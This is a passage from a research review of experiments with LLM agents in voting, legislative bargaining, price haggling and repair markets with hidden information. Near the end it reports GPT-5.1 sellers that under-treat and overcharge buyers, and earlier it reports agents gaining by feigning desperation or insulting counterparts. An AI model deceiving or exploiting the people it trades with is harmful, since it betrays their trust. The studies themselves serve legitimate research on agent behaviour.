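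Some of the benchmark's definitions may need changing before anyone runs it. Plurality ballots are full rankings, although only first place counts, so an agent that puts its true favourite first but shuffles the rest would be marked as manipulating. Under approval voting, an honest ballot must approve exactly the top half of the options, rounded up, so an agent that approves only its favourite would also count as dishonest. The design also limits replies to 256 tokens (roughly 200 words) and asks for the ballot alone, which leaves little room to work out who would win.

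Comparisons between voting rules will also need care. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues cite a study by Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit, who trained more than 100,000 neural networks to manipulate elections with limited information. Borda was comparatively easy for the networks to manipulate, and instant runoff was hard. Random ballots, however, succeed more often under instant runoff than under Borda, so a model could score well under instant runoff largely by luck.

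The closest results for LLM agents come from matching schemes, which use the rankings that participants submit to assign them to places, such as students to schools. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026), agents that misreported their preferences got better matches under the Boston mechanism, which favours people who rank an option first. Under EADA, a more complicated procedure for assigning places, misreporting often left them worse off, even when the right misreport should have improved their match.

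### Do LLM voters resemble people?

Most earlier experiments with LLM voters measured how closely the models resemble human voters. The voters had no assigned payoffs, so theory doesn't predict any particular ballot, and the results can't be used to test for equilibrium play. They show how much a ballot's format can change a model's apparent preferences.

In *LLM Voting* (2024), Yang, Dailisan and colleagues at ETH Zurich took a human experiment in which 180 students voted on how to spend 60,000 Swiss francs on 24 possible city projects, and gave the same task to 180 voters based on GPT-4 Turbo and 180 based on LLaMA-2. The ballots came in four formats: approving any number of projects, picking exactly five, dividing ten points, or ranking a top five. For each format, the researchers ordered the projects by total support, then compared the orders using a coefficient that is 1 when two orders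 are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other.

Average agreement between ballot formats was 0.81 for people, 0.71 for GPT-4 and 0.45 for LLaMA-2. Of the formats, ranked ballots agreed best with the others for people and worst for LLaMA-2. GPT-4 was most consistent when dividing points. LLaMA-2 often assigned more than the ten points it was allowed.

The order of the list also mattered. When it was reversed, LLaMA-2's votes produced a set of winners that bore little relation to the original one (−0.2). GPT-4 was less affected by a reversed list, but when the researchers reversed only the projects' ID numbers, some of its least popular projects moved up. Neither model simply favoured whatever came first. Individual replies didn't reveal the problem, because each included a convincing reason for its choices. The human experiment didn't vary the order, so people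 may be similarly affected.

Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2024), in *Generative AI voting*, ran a larger study, with more than 50,000 simulated voters based on the profiles of real ones. In US national elections, with two options, the models matched the real voter's choice 84.5 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. In a vote on city projects in Aarau, Switzerland, they matched an average of only 5.7 per cent of individual choices, compared with 28 per cent in a hypothetical survey before the vote.

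Consistency between formats was 97 per cent for people and between 71 and 76 per cent for the four models with reported averages. Llama3-8B was the most consistent of the four because it kept choosing from the same small set of projects. A model can therefore be consistent without representing anyone well. A tactical voter also has good reason to vote differently when the rule changes, so inconsistency isn't always a fault.

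The abstract of the journal version of *Generative AI voting* (2026) attributes the inconsistencies to "complex preferential ballot formats". The study used single-choice, approval, score and point ballots, so this finding does not cover ranked ballots. The evidence that ranking in particular causes problems comes from Yang and colleagues' LLaMA-2 voters; GPT-4 was less affected.

Some of the errors cancel out when many ballots are added together. Simulated and real electorates agreed on about 70 per cent of the outcome under two proportional rules, which spread the Aarau budget more evenly among voters. This was 31.6 per cent higher than under a rule that funds the most popular projects first. Part of the advantage arises because proportional rules fund more projects, and cheaper ones. The advantage fell to 22.8 per cent when Majumdar and colleagues compared equal numbers of winning projects.

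Agents that behave like people can also share their prejudices. In *To Mask or to Mirror* (2025), human groups elected leaders with names and genders either visible or hidden, and LLM agents then simulated matching groups. Some models reproduced the human biases and others concealed them.

What models can see affects how they vote, even when the question has a right answer. In *Beyond the Strongest LLM* (2025), several models answered difficult science questions and then voted on whose answer to use. Revealing who wrote each answer raised the share of votes that GPT-5 cast for itself from 81 to 88 per cent, and ties became more common. When the models could see the running tally, the first answer to receive a vote won 68 per cent of the time, up from 54 per cent. Following earlier votes is sensible if they carry information, but some models cited the majority itself as their reason. Wang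 and Zhang also found, in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026), that models chose differently when the same vote was described in two logically equivalent ways, often moving towards the less risky option.

### One offer and three votes

*Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026) tested LLM agents in a game where theory does predict what they should do. Three representatives each try to get the best payoff for their own group. One of them, the agenda setter, makes a single final offer from a menu of plans, and all three vote on it. If the offer fails, every group receives a fallback payoff. The table shows one of the menus.

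| Plan | Agenda setter | Requesting party | Third party | Groups that gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-group deal | 77 | 33 | 71 | 2 |
| Agenda setter's compromise | 57 | 47 | 50 | 3 |
| Requested compromise | 51 | 58 | 60 | 3 |
| Fallback | 41 | 42 | 42 | 0 |

The prediction comes from backward induction, starting with the vote. Only two outcomes are left at that point, so a representative does best to vote yes when the offer beats the fallback and no when it pays less. The agenda setter can foresee this. If $u_1(p)$ is the agenda setter's payoff from plan $p$, $G(p)$ is the number of groups that gain from it and $q$ is the number of yes votes required, the predicted offer solves

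$$\max_p \; u_1(p) \quad \text{subject to} \quad G(p) \ge q.$$

Under majority rule, $q$ is 2. The two-group deal passes with the votes of the agenda setter and the third party, and it gives the agenda setter 77, its highest available payoff. Under unanimity, $q$ is 3, and the requesting party would veto that deal because its payoff of 33 is below its threshold of 42. The agenda setter should therefore offer whichever of the two compromises is better for its own group, which gives it 57. The requested compromise would also pass but gives the agenda setter only 51.

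Neither rule is clearly better for a designer. In this example, unanimity protects the requesting party from a loss of 9 points, but the plan predicted under unanimity gives the three groups 154 points in total, compared with 181 under majority rule.

Economists expect much the same in longer legislative games. *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining* (2025) credits Baron and Ferejohn (1989) with the principle that a skilled proposer keeps the winning coalition small and recruits the partners who will accept the least. The paper adds that even fairly simple procedures make those partners hard to identify. Ali's game avoids this difficulty because it ends after one offer and the agenda setter can see all payoffs.

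### GPT-4.1 under both rules

Ali first had GPT-4.1 play all three roles in 18 games, each under both rules. Each menu had eight plans, more than the one above. In 12 of the games the groups' interests conflicted, but exactly one plan would have benefited everyone. The agenda setter can therefore always propose a plan that will pass and that it prefers to the fallback, so theory predicts an agreement every time under either rule.

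After an opening offer and counteroffers from the other two representatives, the agenda setter made its final offer. Ali ran this last stage twice per game, once showing only the plans the representatives had named and once adding their messages, for a total of 24 votes under each rule. Under majority rule, 15 of the 24 offers passed, and each made one group worse off. Only two passed under unanimity, and both benefited everyone. Adding the messages had no clear effect on how much the agenda setter conceded.

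In 22 of 24 cases under unanimity, the groups failed to adopt the compromise that would have benefited all of them. The agenda setter put it to a vote only in the two cases where it passed, and the other representatives proposed it in none of their 24 counteroffers. When all three groups' interests were aligned, the best plan passed every time under both rules, so the agents could handle the voting procedure.

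Unanimity still gave individual groups more protection than majority rule. Every deal under majority rule passed by two votes to one, so a unanimity requirement would have blocked all 15 on the same ballots. Over all 18 games, the lowest payoff to any group was about 5 points higher on average under unanimity, on a scale of 0 to 100. In experiments that Ali cites, three-person bargaining among people was also slow under unanimity, though those participants could keep negotiating.

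To test whether the agenda setter was misjudging the votes, Ali asked it for new final offers in the saved games. Some prompts included an aid that counted the groups gaining from each plan, restated the number of votes needed, and told the agenda setter to assume that representatives vote for gains and against losses. In the 12 conflict games under unanimity, GPT-4.1 proposed the compromise once with the standard instructions and nine times with the aid. Nobody voted on these new offers, and the aid combined several kinds of help.

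### Good votes on bad offers

Ali then isolated the effect of the count in games with Qwen3-Next-80B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. Each game had a four-plan menu like the one in the table and required unanimity. The party that stood to lose from the two-group deal first publicly requested a plan. Two copies of the agenda setter received the same request, payoffs and reminder that three yes votes were needed, but only one also saw the count of groups that would gain from each plan. Each copy's offer then went to a new vote.

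The requesting party asked for a plan that would benefit everyone in all 60 games. The next table shows what the agenda setter offered.

| Final offer | Without the count | With the count | Result of the votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda setter's compromise (predicted) | 2 | 14 | All passed |
| Requested compromise | 4 | 17 | All passed |
| Plan that harms the requesting party | 54 | 29 | All failed |

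Showing the count raised the agreement rate from 10 to 52 per cent, a gain of 42 percentage points (95 per cent interval 19 to 59). An earlier set of 60 games had a larger increase, from 1 agreement to 37, but in that set only the agenda setter shown the count was reminded of the three-vote requirement. Because the two sets used different games, the difference between the two effects doesn't measure the reminder's contribution.

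All the harmful mistakes in the final experiment were in the offers. The voters approved all 37 offers that helped all three groups, and the requesting party vetoed all 83 that would have harmed it. Unlike the fishers who voted against expulsions that would have improved their own chances, these agents voted in their own interests. Some of this accuracy is due to selection, because Ali used a model only if it passed a screening test that included rejecting every offer that would leave it worse off when its vote was decisive. The voters' prompts also made the comparison between the offer and the fallback for them.

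The agenda setters made two kinds of mistake. The worse one was offering a plan that was bound to fail, which, with the payoffs shown earlier, leaves the agenda setter's group with 41 points instead of the 57 it could have had. The other was offering the requested compromise. This leaves the group only 6 points below the prediction and gives the other two groups more, so a designer might not consider it a mistake. Without the count, the agenda setter offered a plan that was bound to fail in 90 per cent of games. It would have done better by choosing at random, since two of the four plans benefited everyone.

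Even when reminded that three yes votes were necessary, and able to see every group's payoffs, the agenda setter usually offered the plan that paid its own group most, so its problem wasn't ignorance of the voting rule. It didn't compare the other groups' payoffs with their fallbacks. The count does that comparison for it, but may not lead it to think about votes. As Ali points out, it could succeed just by picking any plan marked with a three. The nearly even split between the two compromises fits this explanation better than careful maximising, which would have favoured the agenda setter's own compromise.

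The voting record alone would be misleading about these failures, because it shows the requesting party repeatedly blocking deals even though that party had asked for a plan that everyone should have accepted. Sending its request straight to a vote would have put a mutually beneficial plan on the ballot in all 60 games. Ali did not test that rule, and tested the count with binding votes only on this model and only under unanimity. Under majority rule, the count could just as easily help an agenda setter find a deal that leaves one group out.

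## Bargaining with impatience and private information

Ali's game ended after a single offer. Most negotiations allow counteroffers, so the outcome also depends on how much each side loses from delay and what each side knows about the other. Theory gives exact predictions for simple cases of this kind. In the closest test of these predictions, LLM agents usually agreed on nearly the most valuable deal available, but they took too long to reach it, and the division of the gains depended heavily on which models were bargaining.

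### Offers, counteroffers and the cost of waiting

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. In the subgame-perfect equilibrium, the proposer keeps almost everything and the responder accepts. But in experiments since Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze's in 1982, human responders have often rejected low offers. The literature review in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) reports that LLM agents tend to reject low offers too unless the prompt tells them to act as purely rational maximisers, though this varies with the model and the prompt.

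Rubinstein analysed a version without a last round in 1982. The players take turns to make offers until one accepts, and each round of delay multiplies the value of the money by a discount factor $\delta$. Suppose that whoever is proposing can expect a share $x$. A responder who refuses becomes the next proposer and gets $x$ one round later, which is worth $\delta x$ now. The proposer therefore has to offer $\delta x$ and keeps the rest, so

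$$x = 1 - \delta x, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad x = \frac{1}{1+\delta}.$$

If both players have a discount factor of 0.9, the first proposer gets about 53 per cent. If both discount factors are zero, a delayed agreement is worth nothing, so the game becomes an ultimatum game.

When the players differ in patience, a proposer with discount factor $\delta_1$ facing a responder with $\delta_2$ gets a share of $(1-\delta_2)/(1-\delta_1\delta_2)$. A buyer with a factor of 0.4 who makes the first offer to a seller with 0.9 gets 16 per cent. If the factors are reversed, the buyer gets 94 per cent. The players agree in the first round in every case, so their patience affects how they split the surplus but not when they agree.

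A deadline can change the division substantially. If the tenth round is the last, its proposer can make an ultimatum. With a discount factor of 0.9 on both sides, backward induction gives the player who opens in round one only 34 per cent, because the other player makes the final offer.

### When a deal may not exist

In Rubinstein's model, each player knows what is at stake for the other, but in many sales the buyer doesn't know the seller's cost and the seller doesn't know what the item is worth to the buyer. When the possible values and costs overlap, neither side can be sure a profitable deal exists. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no set of rules can then ensure that trade happens whenever the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost, as long as taking part is voluntary, both sides act in their own interest and no outsider contributes money.

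For example, suppose the buyer's value is 70 and the seller's cost is 40. A buyer who pays the seller's reported cost has no reason to understate the value, and a seller who receives the buyer's reported value has no reason to overstate the cost. Both would report honestly, but the buyer would pay 40 and the seller would receive 70, so the remaining 30 would have to come from outside money.

Without a subsidy, both sides hold out for a better price and lose some deals. In 1983, Chatterjee and Samuelson studied a sealed-bid version, in which each side names a price and they trade at the midpoint if the bid is at least as high as the ask. If values and costs are spread evenly between 0 and 100, there is an equilibrium in which the buyer bids two thirds of their value plus 8.3, and the seller asks for two thirds of their cost plus 25. A buyer with a value of 70 then bids 55 and a seller with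 a cost of 50 asks for 58.3, so they don't trade, although both would gain at a price of 60. In this equilibrium, trade happens only when the value exceeds the cost by at least 25, and the players realise 84 per cent of the possible gains.

### A supply contract with a known equilibrium

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) provides the closest comparison of LLM agents with a bargaining equilibrium, using a game that Feng, Lai and Lu solved in 2015. In that game, only one side has private information and a profitable deal always exists, so the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't rule out an efficient outcome.

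A seller makes a product for \$30 a unit, and a buyer resells it for \$60. The buyer knows whether average demand will be 80 units or 40, while the seller considers the two equally likely. They bargain over a quantity and a total payment, taking turns for up to ten rounds. The best order is 80 units if demand is high, which gives the two firms an expected profit of about \$2,161 to divide, and 40 units if demand is low, which gives them about \$961.

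A buyer with high demand has a reason to hide it, because a seller who believes demand is low will accept a smaller payment. But to pretend convincingly, the buyer must also order fewer units, and so loses sales. In equilibrium, a seller who opens makes an offer that only a high-demand buyer accepts. A buyer who refuses it reveals low demand, and the seller accepts the buyer's counteroffer in round two. If the buyer opens, the quantity in the first offer reveals the level of demand, and the two agree in round one. Averaged over these cases, agreement takes 1.25 rounds.

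Liang and Xu tested nine models, three each from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, ranging from older, weaker models to flagships such as GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Pro and Qwen3-Max. In the main experiment, each model bargained with itself in 16 cases, which covered every combination of the two demand levels, two possible openers and four combinations of patience. Each model repeated each case 15 times, making 2,160 negotiations. Variations brought the total to 9,840. The prompts included the costs, prices, probabilities and both sides' discount factors, but not the equilibrium strategy.

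### Good contracts, reached late

The agents reached a deal in 98.9 per cent of negotiations and realised 95.4 per cent of the possible profit. The flagship models realised 98.9 per cent. But agreement took 2.98 rounds on average, more than twice as long as in equilibrium. When profit is discounted for each round of delay, using the discount factors in the prompt, the agents kept only 66 per cent of the possible profit, compared with 96 per cent in equilibrium. Delay alone cost between 21 and 34 per cent, depending on how patient the two sides were.

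A round takes a few seconds, so these losses are not literal, and Liang and Xu treat them as a stress test. Still, the agents were prompted to maximise their discounted profit, so they should have hurried. For a buyer with a discount factor of 0.4, a deal in round three is worth 16 per cent of what the same deal is worth in round one. Yet negotiations with such buyers lasted 2.6 rounds on average.

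One cause of the delay was the sellers' opening offers, which averaged 60.5 units, almost exactly halfway between 40 and 80. In equilibrium, the opening offer is meant to separate the two kinds of buyer, but an offer in the middle suits neither and so doesn't separate them. Buyers who made the opening offer came closer to the theory, asking for 77.8 units when demand was high and 41.6 when it was low.

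The prompt may be partly responsible too. It included the statement, shown to both agents, that "the proposer gets a larger share of surplus than the responder". Since the roles switch after every refusal, an agent that believes this has a reason to refuse an offer and make its own. With full information, discount factors of 0.9 and a ten-round limit, the statement is false even for the opening offer. Liang and Xu also tried a prompt that didn't mention discounting, and negotiations took 4.0 rounds instead of 3.4. That prompt still included the statement about proposers, so the statement's effect remains unknown.

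Some weak models also agreed to contracts that lost them money, although their prompts forbade it. This happened in 36 per cent of GPT-4o-mini's deals and 20 per cent of Qwen2.5-14B's, but in none of the flagships'. One buyer with low demand proposed to pay \$2,400 for 40 units and wrote that this left a small profit margin, although its expected revenue was \$2,161. The other seven models, all with reasoning ability, made such deals in at most 3 per cent of cases. Liang and Xu recommend using a program to calculate each side's profit before a contract becomes binding, which would catch these errors.

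### How much patience explains

The next table compares the buyer's share of the profit with the equilibrium share, averaged over the nine models.

| Buyer's discount factor | Seller's discount factor | Buyer's equilibrium share (%) | Buyer's actual share (%) | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 51 | 52 | 3.4 |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 25 | 51 | 3.1 |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 13 | 40 | 2.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 91 | 71 | 2.8 |

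The more patient side did better when the difference in patience was large, as theory predicts, but the agents' splits were much closer to equal than the equilibrium split. A moderate difference had no visible effect. Lowering the buyer's discount factor from 0.9 to 0.7 should halve the buyer's share, but the share hardly changed.

Liang and Xu report that patience accounts for 90 per cent of the explained variance in how agents divided the profit. But the four factors in that calculation (patience, demand, opener and the model's capability tier) together explain only 15 per cent of the variance, so patience explains about 14 per cent of the total. The calculation also leaves out the model's provider, so it can't show that patience matters more than provider. When models bargained with themselves, Qwen models gave the buyer 70 per cent of the profit on average, Google's 50 per cent and OpenAI's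 40 per cent. The 30-point gap between Qwen and OpenAI is about as large as the gap between the patience settings most and least favourable to the buyer.

In these experiments, an agent's patience is set by a discount factor in its prompt, so a firm can choose it. Liang and Xu point out that this number need not match the firm's true discount factor. They calculated what firms with a true factor of 0.9 would have earned by giving their agent 0.9, 0.7 or 0.4 while the other side stayed at 0.9. Sellers earned the most on average with the true value for all nine models. Buyers did better with an understated factor for five of the nine, although in Rubinstein's game looking less patient only weakens a player's position. GPT-5-mini buyers earned \$234 more at 0.7 than at 0.9. When the true factor was 0.7, sellers did best with an overstated 0.9 for seven of the nine models.

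A firm should be careful about copying these settings, because picking the best of three averages after seeing the results tends to exaggerate the gain. Permutation tests do confirm that the setting affects profits. The other agent also received the false number as a fact, whereas a real trading partner might not believe it, or might adjust its own agent in response. Liang and Xu leave that two-sided game to future work.

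### Choosing a model as a move in the game

Liang and Xu also had the three flagships bargain with each other in both roles. Swapping the roles within a pair shifted the buyer's share by 7 to 18 points. For example, the buyer got 79 per cent when Gemini-3-Pro bought from Qwen3-Max, but 61 per cent when the roles were swapped.

If each firm chooses its own agent, these results define a second game, where the moves are the choices of model. The table shows the buyer's average profit and then the seller's for each pair of models, in dollars and without discounting.

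| Buyer's model | Seller uses GPT-5.2 | Seller uses Gemini-3-Pro | Seller uses Qwen3-Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 607 / 926 | 691 / 843 | 972 / 467 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 845 / 711 | 836 / 721 | 1,158 / 315 |
| Qwen3-Max | 918 / 616 | 957 / 587 | 1,405 / 131 |

A buyer earns most with Qwen3-Max whichever model the seller uses, so choosing it is a dominant strategy. Against a buyer using Qwen3-Max, a seller earns most with GPT-5.2, at \$616. The only equilibrium among these three models is for the buyer to use Qwen3-Max and the seller to use GPT-5.2. The seller's choice is less certain than the buyer's, since a seller using Gemini-3-Pro earned only \$29 less. The choice of model mostly affects how the two firms split the profit, because their combined profit never differs by more than 8 per cent between combinations.

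This result conflicts with Liang and Xu's own ranking, in which Gemini-3-Pro is the strongest model in mixed pairings. As a buyer, it took an average of 67 per cent from the other two providers' sellers, while Qwen3-Max took 60 per cent. But Gemini-3-Pro's average includes games against Qwen3-Max, which concedes by far the most as a seller. Qwen3-Max's average doesn't, because a model can't face itself in a mixed pairing. Against every seller, Qwen3-Max earned more as a buyer than Gemini-3-Pro did.

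Delay can change the equilibrium, because Qwen3-Max is a slow buyer. It needed 4.1 rounds on average to agree with a GPT-5.2 seller, while a GPT-5.2 buyer needed 2.7. In a rough calculation from these averages, the equilibrium does not change if each round costs both firms 10 per cent of their profit, but both firms do best with GPT-5.2 if each round costs 30 per cent.

Across providers, the stronger model isn't always the better choice, but among OpenAI's models it was. A GPT-5.2 seller gave up 35 per cent of the profit to a GPT-5-mini buyer, while a GPT-5-mini seller gave up 52 per cent to a GPT-5.2 buyer. Bargaining style also seems to involve more than persuasive language. When Liang and Xu allowed only numerical offers, without messages, the three providers ranked in the same order, although GPT-5-mini's buyer share rose from 42 to 51 per cent.

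### Haggling with secret limits

*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) studies the harder case, in which neither side knows whether a deal is possible. Language-model agents haggled over single items from Craigslist and Amazon listings. The buyer had a secret maximum price and the seller a secret minimum. Five models each played both roles against every model, including themselves. Each pairing of buyer and seller negotiated over 600 items, for a total of 15,000 negotiations. For 400 of the items, the buyer's maximum was at least the seller's minimum, and for the other 200 no price suited both.

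OpenAI's o3 did best in both roles. As a seller it opened at three times its minimum price, while the other models opened at about twice theirs, and it then made larger concessions than they did. Despite its high opening price, it closed 96 per cent of the possible deals and took 77 per cent of the gains from them. As a buyer it closed 98 per cent and took 47 per cent of the gains. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most accommodating buyer, but it closed only 86 per cent of the possible deals, the lowest rate of any model, and took 24 per cent of the gains.

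Closing 98 per cent of possible deals is consistent with the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, which rules out a guarantee that every worthwhile trade will happen, but not a rule that misses only a few. The theorem also assumes that both sides play an equilibrium, and Bergemann and colleagues didn't calculate one for their game. Their tournament shows which bargaining style beat the others, but not whether o3's style was a best reply to them. The prompts also recommended tactics such as aggressive opening offers and slow concessions, so the results partly measure how well each model followed advice.

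When no price suited both sides, the right result was no deal. All five models mostly managed this, but o3, as the buyer, sometimes got weaker models to sell at a loss. GPT-4.1 sold to o3 below its own minimum price in 11.5 per cent of these cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 9.5 per cent, although a seller can avoid this mistake by comparing the offer with its minimum price.

### The pull of the first number

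The success of o3's high opening prices fits anchoring, a bias long observed in people, in which the first number mentioned pulls later ones towards it. Experiments in *NegotiationArena*, an early testbed for bargaining between language models, had already shown signs of the same bias. *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (2024), which introduced the testbed, found that GPT-4 was generally the best negotiator of its time, and that agents could significantly raise their payoffs by pretending to be desperate or insulting the other side.

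Anchoring persists in models with better reasoning. *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) reports strong numerical anchoring in Claude 4.5 Sonnet (a correlation of about 0.78) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.91). In 100 negotiations between copies of the same model, sellers who valued the item differently often opened at the same few prices, most noticeably 50, so they were responding to familiar numbers instead of their own valuations. General ability was a poor guide to bargaining success in this study too. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini score very similarly on general benchmarks but performed quite differently as negotiators.

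A high correlation between opening and final offers can also arise without any bias. In the supply-contract game, the quantity in a buyer's opening offer correlated at 0.91 with the contract quantity. Most of that reflects demand, since buyers who needed 80 units opened and finished near 80. Among buyers with the same demand, Liang and Xu found correlations of only 0.31 to 0.35 for quantity but above 0.6 for payment, so opening offers may have influenced the price more than the quantity.

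### What training changed

Bergemann and colleagues also tried to train two small open-weight models, Qwen3 8B and 14B, to negotiate better. The models first learned to imitate transcripts of DeepSeek-R1 bargaining with itself. They then practised against GPT-4.1 using reinforcement learning, with rewards for valid actions, consistent offers and a large share of the gains.

Imitation roughly doubled the models' share of the gains in most cases. Against GPT-4.1, the 8B model's share as a buyer rose from 22 to 41 per cent. The improvement carried over to o3-mini, which neither stage had used, where the share rose from 11 to 36 per cent. The improvement was especially large for cheap items, where the two limits are close together. But most of the trained models closed fewer deals. The 14B model's deal rate as a seller against GPT-4.1 fell from 97 to 49 per cent.

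Reinforcement learning then largely undid both changes. The 14B seller's deal rate rose to 99 per cent and its share of the gains returned to 40 per cent, almost exactly its original level. Bergemann and colleagues attribute this to the reward. The outcome reward was zero whether an agent walked away from a bad deal or accepted a loss, and positive for any profitable deal. The 8B model's sellers also began accepting losses more often again. When no mutually profitable deal was possible, they sold to GPT-4.1 at a loss in 4 per cent of cases before training, 0.5 per cent after imitation and 4 per cent after reinforcement learning.

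The share of the gains makes imitation look better for the 14B seller than it was, because it counts only completed deals. Multiplying that share by the deal rate gives the fraction of all possible gains that the seller captured, which was about 38 per cent before training. After imitation it was at most 34 per cent, even using the highest share that any trained seller reached in any price range. Reinforcement learning against GPT-4.1 raised it to 40 per cent. This practice therefore corrected the seller's tendency after imitation to turn down too many deals, and would have left its owner better off.

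An excessive tendency to close deals can't on its own explain the 8B buyer's results. Its share of the possible gains rose from 12 to 28 per cent after imitation and fell to 14 per cent after reinforcement learning. If the published figures are right, its deal rate against GPT-4.1 was 69.8 per cent after each stage, so reinforcement learning halved its share without raising the deal rate. The deal rates after the two stages are also identical against o3-mini, which suggests a possible reporting error.

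### Fair-looking trades

When two sides value goods differently, an equal split can leave both with less than they could have had. Albayaydh and Zhao had two agents divide 100 units each of goods A and B. One agent valued A at 2 points per unit and B at 1, and the other had the opposite values. Splitting both goods equally gives each agent 150 points, but giving each agent all of its preferred good gives them 200 each. The deals that two Llama models reached in ordinary conversation were worth about 75 per cent of the maximum total, the same as the equal split. Requiring offers in a fixed format and checking them with a program raised this to 78 per cent for the smaller model and 83 per cent for the larger one.

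This evidence is weak because there were 30 trials per condition and both models came from the same family. The trials also test whether the agents found the most valuable trade, not whether they played a bargaining equilibrium. In a separate sealed-bid auction, the larger model bid its value of 90 in all 30 trials, while the smaller model did so in only one. Albayaydh and Zhao call this a sharp difference in truthfulness, but the smaller model's bids were all between 75 and 100. Against truthful rivals bidding 40 and 65, any of those bids would win at the same price. In a third task, three agents tried to divide five jobs and failed in 23 of 24 attempts.

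A larger experiment shows that people also favour trades that look fair. Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, had 216 people trade coloured chips in groups of three. Each player started with ten chips of each colour. A green chip was worth 50 cents to everyone, while each player had private values between 10 cents and \$1 for the other colours. If one player values a blue chip at 20 cents and another values it at 90, both gain when the first swaps a blue chip for the second's green one. The players took turns proposing swaps, and each game ended after nine proposals.

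Qian and colleagues then gave the same starting positions to separate groups of GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Bayesian agents. A Bayesian agent is a program that assigns a probability to each value the other players might have. It proposes the trade with the highest expected profit and deletes any values that the other players' decisions rule out. Because the game's equilibrium is too hard to calculate, the researchers compared each group's total gain with the largest possible without leaving any player worse off.

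With three colours, people achieved 59 per cent of this maximum and GPT-4o agents 62 per cent. Across the versions of the game, Gemini 1.5 Pro achieved 42 to 45 per cent and the Bayesian agents 74 to 80 per cent. People and GPT-4o had similar results but traded differently. People tended to propose equal numbers of chips, such as five for five, and the other players often refused. The language models offered more chips than they asked for, sometimes at a loss, and the other players usually accepted. The Bayesian agents asked for more chips than they offered and were often refused.

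The Bayesian agents assume that other players will accept any profitable trade. This gave them an advantage because other Bayesian agents do accept such trades, but the agents might lose that advantage against people who refuse unfair offers. The language models were also from 2024. Qian and colleagues tried two newer ones, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, but neither could reliably propose valid trades.

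Each group contained only one kind of player, which probably inflated the language models' results. An agent that gives away too much loses little when it trades with copies of itself, because their offers are just as generous. A Bayesian agent in the same group would accept those offers and make no generous offers in return.

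## Fraud, broken promises and corruption under formal rules

Participants can defeat the purpose of an institution either with moves the rules allow, as when sellers keep prices high without an agreement or voters cast tactical ballots, or by breaking a rule, which can benefit them when enforcement is weak. To stop a permitted move, a designer has to change the rules, the payoffs or the agents' instructions, while stopping rule-breaking requires detection, penalties or a program that blocks the forbidden action. Most experiments on dishonest LLM agents measure permitted moves, even when the researchers call them fraud or deception.

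### Repairs that the customer can't judge

Suppose a car breaks down, and the mechanic can tell whether it needs a big repair or a small one, but the owner can't. The mechanic can under-treat (do the small repair when the car needs the big one), over-treat (do the big repair when the small one would be enough) or overcharge (do the small repair and bill for the big one). Economists call such services credence goods, because buyers have to trust the seller about what they need. Medical and legal services are often credence goods too.

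Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, built a market of this kind with GPT-5.1 agents, using the design of Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter's 2011 experiment with people. Four sellers each post a price for each of the two repairs. Four buyers then each choose a seller or stay out, which pays \$1.60. Half of all problems are big. Solving a problem is worth \$10 to the buyer, and the small repair costs the seller \$2 and the big one \$6. The basic version permits all three kinds of cheating.

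In theory, a selfish seller in the basic version always does the small repair and charges for the big one, and buyers foresee this. The small repair solves half the problems, so a visit is worth an average of \$5 minus the price to a buyer. Competition brings the price down to \$3, so on average a buyer earns \$2 and a seller \$1 per visit.

Under liability, sellers must solve the problem. They still overcharge, but competition holds the price at \$5, and buyers earn \$5. Under verifiability, buyers can see which repair the seller did, so sellers can't overcharge, but they still prefer the repair with the higher markup. A seller who charges \$3 for one repair and \$7 for the other earns \$1 on either, so has no reason to cheat. Buyers should therefore choose only such sellers, and again earn \$5.

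Reputation lets buyers recognise a seller who has treated them badly. If the players are selfish and know which round is the last, then by backward induction reputation does not affect how they play.

### Sellers that cheat and buyers that watch the price

In one-shot markets without extra rules, GPT-5.1 sellers with no assigned objective asked for \$5 and \$8 on average, and no buyer entered. Under liability, every buyer entered, although the sellers charged \$8 rather than the predicted \$5. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025), an earlier study by Erlei, also found full participation and prices near \$8 under liability.

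Under verifiability, sellers without an objective charged \$4 and \$7, which made the small repair more profitable. All the buyers entered, even though a buyer who expected under-treatment would earn \$1 on average, less than by staying out. Sellers told to maximise their own payoff charged \$5 and \$9, which made both repairs equally profitable, and no buyer entered. Erlei and Meub conclude that buyers respond to price levels and ignore what markups reveal about incentives. However, the buyers who stayed out were right in practice, because these sellers mostly intended to cheat despite the equal profits.

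When the same agents met for 16 rounds, prices fell and most buyers entered. The table compares these markets with the human experiment, without verifiability or reputation. Profits are averages per person per round.

| Sellers | Buyers who trade (%) | Customers per active seller | Price paid (\$) | Under-treatment (%) | Overcharging (%) | Seller's profit (\$) | Buyer's profit (\$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
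| People | 73 | 1.5 | 5.35 | 73 | 79 | 2.36 | 1.21 |
| GPT-5.1, no objective | 77 | 3.0 | 4.66 | 100 | 62 | 2.04 | 1.61 |
| GPT-5.1, own payoff | 67 | 3.2 | 3.95 | 100 | 99 | 1.31 | 2.50 |
| GPT-5.1, fairness | 100 | 3.9 | 4.37 | 2 | 4 | −0.01 | 5.55 |
| GPT-5.1, joint payoff | 100 | 3.5 | 3.43 | 6 | 7 | −0.82 | 6.23 |

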